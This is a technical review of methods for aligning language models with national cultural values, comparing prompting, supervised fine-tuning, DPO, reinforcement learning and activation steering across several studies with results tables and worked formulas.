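| Prompting | An instruction, or a description of the country | While the instruction stands | Delete the instruction |
| Activation steering | Contrasting examples and access to the model's internal activity | While the software adds the vector | Stop adding it |
| SFT | Questions with target answers | Permanently | Restore the old parameters |
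| DPO | Questions with chosen and rejected answers | Permanently | Restore the old parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions and a judge that scores answers | Permanently | Restore the old parameters |

If the developer trains with LoRA, the change is not strictly permanent, because it sits in a small set of added parameters that the developer can remove.

Few studies directly compare DPO with other methods on cultural values. In PLURAL, DPO did better than naming the user's country in the prompt, and in the CARE experiments it did better than SFT. Bhatia and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and SimPO, but used very different learning rates. Most other evidence comes from experiments that did not include DPO.

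### Prompting

Wedgwood and colleagues asked four frontier models 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), for 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to those of survey respondents, compared with its plain answers in English, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | Predict a person's answer | Usable predictions |
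|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4's best result cut its distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The distance could not have reached zero, because the 21,008 answers include only one for each combination of question, country and prompt. If 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a single "agree" is 0.40 away from their answers.

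Prediction worked best for countries that differ visibly from the English-speaking world, such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and on questions about religion. It nearly failed for Britain, Canada and the United States, where GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025 and Qwen moved further away. About 40% of Qwen's answers for these countries got worse and only a quarter improved. Trust in institutions was hard to predict everywhere. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than Indians report, and failed to predict the high trust that people in China report. Models seem to predict broad contrasts between cultures better than small differences, which they handle badly.

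When asked to predict Arabic speakers' answers, Jais-2-8B, a model built for the region, moved slightly away from them (−0.022), while the four larger models moved closer by 0.036 to 0.121.

"I am from Egypt" is the closest of these prompts to what a user might write, and it gained at most 0.038. The prompt that worked best has the model predict what an average Egyptian would do, whereas someone deciding whether to take a job abroad would be asking for advice.

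### Supervised fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey answers takes little compute, but it can improve one group's results while worsening another's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this on the question about the importance of God. For each model, the researchers used the normalised Wasserstein distance to find the five groups it matched worst, then trained it on those groups' answers to non-religious WVS questions. Training the Polish model Bielik-11B took 1,180 examples from Americans and less than 14 minutes on one GPU. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B was trained on 1,003 examples from Chinese groups.

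Bielik's distance from its five target groups fell by 16.8%. Qwen's rose by 13.9%. Both models also changed for groups outside the training data, most of all for Chinese respondents:

| Groups outside the training data | Change in Bielik's distance | Change in Qwen's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| American | +6.3% | −13.5% |

Averaged over all these groups, neither model changed significantly, so a single overall score would have hidden the damage.

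The researchers suggest that Qwen was too small, or that its earlier preference tuning made it resistant to correction. But Qwen's ratings moved in the wrong direction, whereas resistance would explain a lack of change. After training, it rated God as even more important for the Chinese group it had matched worst. Bielik's ratings also went up, although its training data came from Americans. Perhaps fine-tuning on numbered answers made both models favour higher numbers. That would improve the match with Americans and Slovaks and worsen it with Chinese respondents, whatever culture the examples came from. Training Bielik on Chinese answers would test this.

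Another weakness of the training target was that each example gave only the group's most common answer, which left out the many members who disagreed. The researchers chose LoRA over DPO so that developers with one GPU could use the method, but the two can be combined, because LoRA determines which parameters training changes and DPO determines the loss. Liang and colleagues used both for MVPBench.

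### Rewarding agreement with cultural norms

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, but it does need a judge to score the model's answers. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for nine countries: Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States.

1. They selected 62 WVS questions that concern values and on which the countries' most common answers differ.
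2. They turned each country's most common answer into a statement, such as that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and grouped the statements into eight themes.
3. The model wrote several answers to each training question. There were 500 questions per country.
4. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the country's statements on the nearest theme. An answer that supported at least one statement earned +1, one that contradicted any statement earned −1, and an unrelated or evasive one earned 0.
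5. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their question and lowered that of answers below it.

The method for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r$ holds the rewards of all the answers to one question. Rewards of +1, 0, 0 and −1 give weights of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the model evades the question four times, all the rewards are 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. A DPO dataset can contain a clear answer that the model would never have written, which is an advantage on topics where it usually stays neutral.

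The table shows results averaged over the nine countries. WVS similarity measures how closely the model's distribution of answers matches the country's, so higher is better. The other test, Hofstede's questionnaire, is scored by distance, so lower is better.

| Method | WVS similarity | Distance on Hofstede's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 246 |
| Prompt with relevant survey statements | 75.1 | 269 |
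| SFT, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 |
| SFT, one model for all nine | 79.5 | 135 |
| CultureRL, one model for all nine | 82.8 | 118 |

CultureRL did better than SFT on both tests, but its gains varied widely by country. The separate model for Iraq rose from 70.80 to 86.35 on WVS similarity, while the one for the United States rose only from 74.37 to 76.72. Prompting almost matched country-by-country SFT on the WVS but made the model worse on Hofstede's questionnaire. The Hofstede results are stronger evidence for training because CultureRL's rewards came from the WVS.

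For eight of the nine countries, the model trained on all nine scored higher on the WVS than the model trained on that country alone. Much of the gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular country, as with the DPO models in PLURAL. It may come from learning to take a position on this kind of question.

One result that Zhao and colleagues count in CultureRL's favour also looks like a failure on closer reading. The question was whether someone who has cut off their family completely should still pay for an elderly relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi CultureRL model answered yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture, and didn't mention the estrangement. The SFT model's answer was vaguer but did address it. In an assistant that gives advice, CultureRL's answer would be the stereotyping that a test with personal details is meant to catch.

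### What Re³Culture adds

CultureRL and the fine-tuning of Bielik both depend on the assumption that survey answers are a good guide to judgements in concrete situations. Yao and colleagues tested that assumption with Re³Culture, their dataset on China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. More than 700 people filled in value questionnaires, then answered realistic questions and ranked the values behind each answer. Re³Culture is a dataset, so it is not an alternative to training methods such as DPO and CultureRL.

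A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted the order of two values in a concrete situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The real connection may be stronger, because a language model matched the values people selected for each situation to Schwartz's ten categories, which probably added errors. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about turning survey answers directly into advice.

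Asking people in a country which answer they prefer will mostly produce DPO pairs that reflect quality. Yao and colleagues examined why users had preferred one chatbot answer to another in PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Even among the pairs whose answers differed most in values, only 10.4% of the explanations mentioned such agreement. The ranked values in Re³Culture could be used to build pairs whose answers prioritise different values.

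Role-playing models were a poor substitute for the participants. The models' answers varied too little, and even random subsets of participants matched the whole community better than the models did.

### How a value vector works

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Xu and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a value. They wrote dilemmas with two options, one upholding a Chinese social value and one going against it, and recorded the hidden states for both. With $\mu_i^{+}$ and $\mu_i^{-}$ as the average states at layer $i$, the value vector is

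$$v_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}}{\lVert \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-} \rVert}$$

When the model later answers a question, the software replaces the hidden state $h_i$ with $h_i + \alpha v_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the vector $v_i = (0.6, 0.8)$. With $\alpha = 1$, a state of (1, 2) becomes (1.6, 2.8).

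Xu and colleagues steered only the half of the layers in which the two averages lay furthest apart. Steering every layer lowered the score and made the output much more repetitive. They also changed a state only if it already pointed at least slightly in the vector's direction, to avoid disturbing answers unrelated to the value. But this rule also excludes states that point away from the value, which may need changing most.

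Across four models and four languages, steering raised the average endorsement of the Chinese values by 5.87 points out of 100. Mistral-7B's low score in Chinese rose from 63.55 to 83.40, while Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.26 points on average. Vectors computed from Chinese text also raised the scores in five other languages. Steering only slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.28 points in science and mathematics and 0.49 in the humanities. Another steering method, based on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many separate features, lowered them by 5.03 and 6.80.

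It is less clear that the vectors represent specifically Chinese values. The options that went against a value often involved nepotism, abuse of power or laziness in office, which few people anywhere would defend. A vector computed from such contrasts may mostly separate responsible behaviour from selfish behaviour, which would also explain why the vectors transfer easily between languages. A better test would use dilemmas on which people in China and elsewhere disagree.

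### Moving one value drags others along

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to steer three small models toward the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They turned survey questions into dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to options A and B.

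Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

The ratio is the movement along the other axis divided by the movement along the intended one, so a perfectly precise method would have a ratio of 0. The three models had ratios between 0.72 and 0.81, which means that a shift toward secular values came with a shift roughly three quarters as large on the axis from survival to self-expression. Making a model less religious would therefore also change its views on homosexuality or political protest.

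Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also related among people, with a correlation of 0.474 between countries. That can explain only part of the effect. If countries were equally spread out along both axes, this correlation would mean an average shift of 0.47 on the second axis for each shift of 1 on the first, well below what steering produced. Countries such as India and Vietnam are interesting targets because they don't all lie on one line.

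Combining the vector with a description of the country in the prompt brought all three models closer to the human data, on average, than either method alone, and cut Llama's entanglement from 0.72 to 0.53. It also affected general knowledge, shown here as the percentage of correct answers on Global-MMLU.

| Model | Unchanged | Country description | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
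| Qwen-3-4B | 73.4 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.8 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 53.6 |

With 1,000 questions, a difference of one or two points may be due to chance, but Gemma's loss of 7.2 points is surely real. The description alone lowered Gemma's score by 4.6 points, so prompting has side effects too.

Entanglement probably occurs with DPO as well as with activation steering, since Arora and colleagues found that DPO toward one value often strengthened others. But nobody computed the ratio for a DPO-trained model in these experiments, so it is unknown which method is more precise.

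### Steering and DPO on the same examples

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues compared their vectors with DPO. Two other papers test both methods, but on individual values rather than a country's values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) derives both from answers that do or don't express one of Schwartz's values, although the answers used for DPO are longer. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses survey statements and their opposites to weaken a chosen value. It picks the layer to steer by the size of the shift on held-out test questions, which would bias the results in favour of steering if the final comparison used the same questions. A fair comparison for a culture would use the same preference pairs to compute a vector and to run DPO, then give both models the same survey and free-text questions.

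Preference optimisation and activation steering can be combined. *YaPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, BiPO, that freezes the model's parameters and learns a steering vector with a DPO-style loss. The vector is trained so that adding it favours the chosen answer and subtracting it favours the rejected one. YaPO learns a sparse vector, which acts on only a few of the model's features, and its tests include cultural alignment. A developer could switch such a vector off as easily as any other steering vector, but would still need good preference pairs to learn it.

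### When to use DPO

DPO is the better choice when the new values have to be the default and the developer can't control how people will run the model. DPO changes the model's parameters, so someone who downloads an open model gets the effects of the training even if they drop the developer's prompt or steering software. DPO also suits cases where the unwanted answer is known. If a model keeps telling people to put their career first, the developer can use that advice as the rejected answers, while SFT only shows the model what to say instead.

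DPO is a poor fit for a model that serves many countries, because the developer would need a separate version for each country and a user in Mumbai might still get the wrong version. A prompt that the user can see and change is easier to correct, even if its effect is smaller. Activation steering is useful for trying out different steering strengths before paying for a training run, provided the developer can accept changes in other values.

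SFT is preferable if the goal is to reproduce a divided population. Suppose 60% of the example answers support something and 40% oppose it, and let $q$ be the model's probability of support. The SFT loss for the choice of side is

$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log (1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.6$, wherever the model started. The exact DPO solution depends on the starting odds and on $\beta$, and can turn the same 60–40 split into near unanimity. In practice the advantage is less certain, since Zhang and colleagues found that SFT on survey answers also made models far too uniform. Developers would have to train on individual people's answers, not on each group's most common one, and check the resulting spread.

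When a model almost never gives the target answer, SFT can also prepare it for DPO. A few hundred examples could make family-first advice common enough for DPO to strengthen it. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort mainly when the developer has a judge that people from the culture have checked. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements with human labels on 101 answers and found 81% agreement, but all the answers were for China, so its rewards for the other eight countries remain untested.
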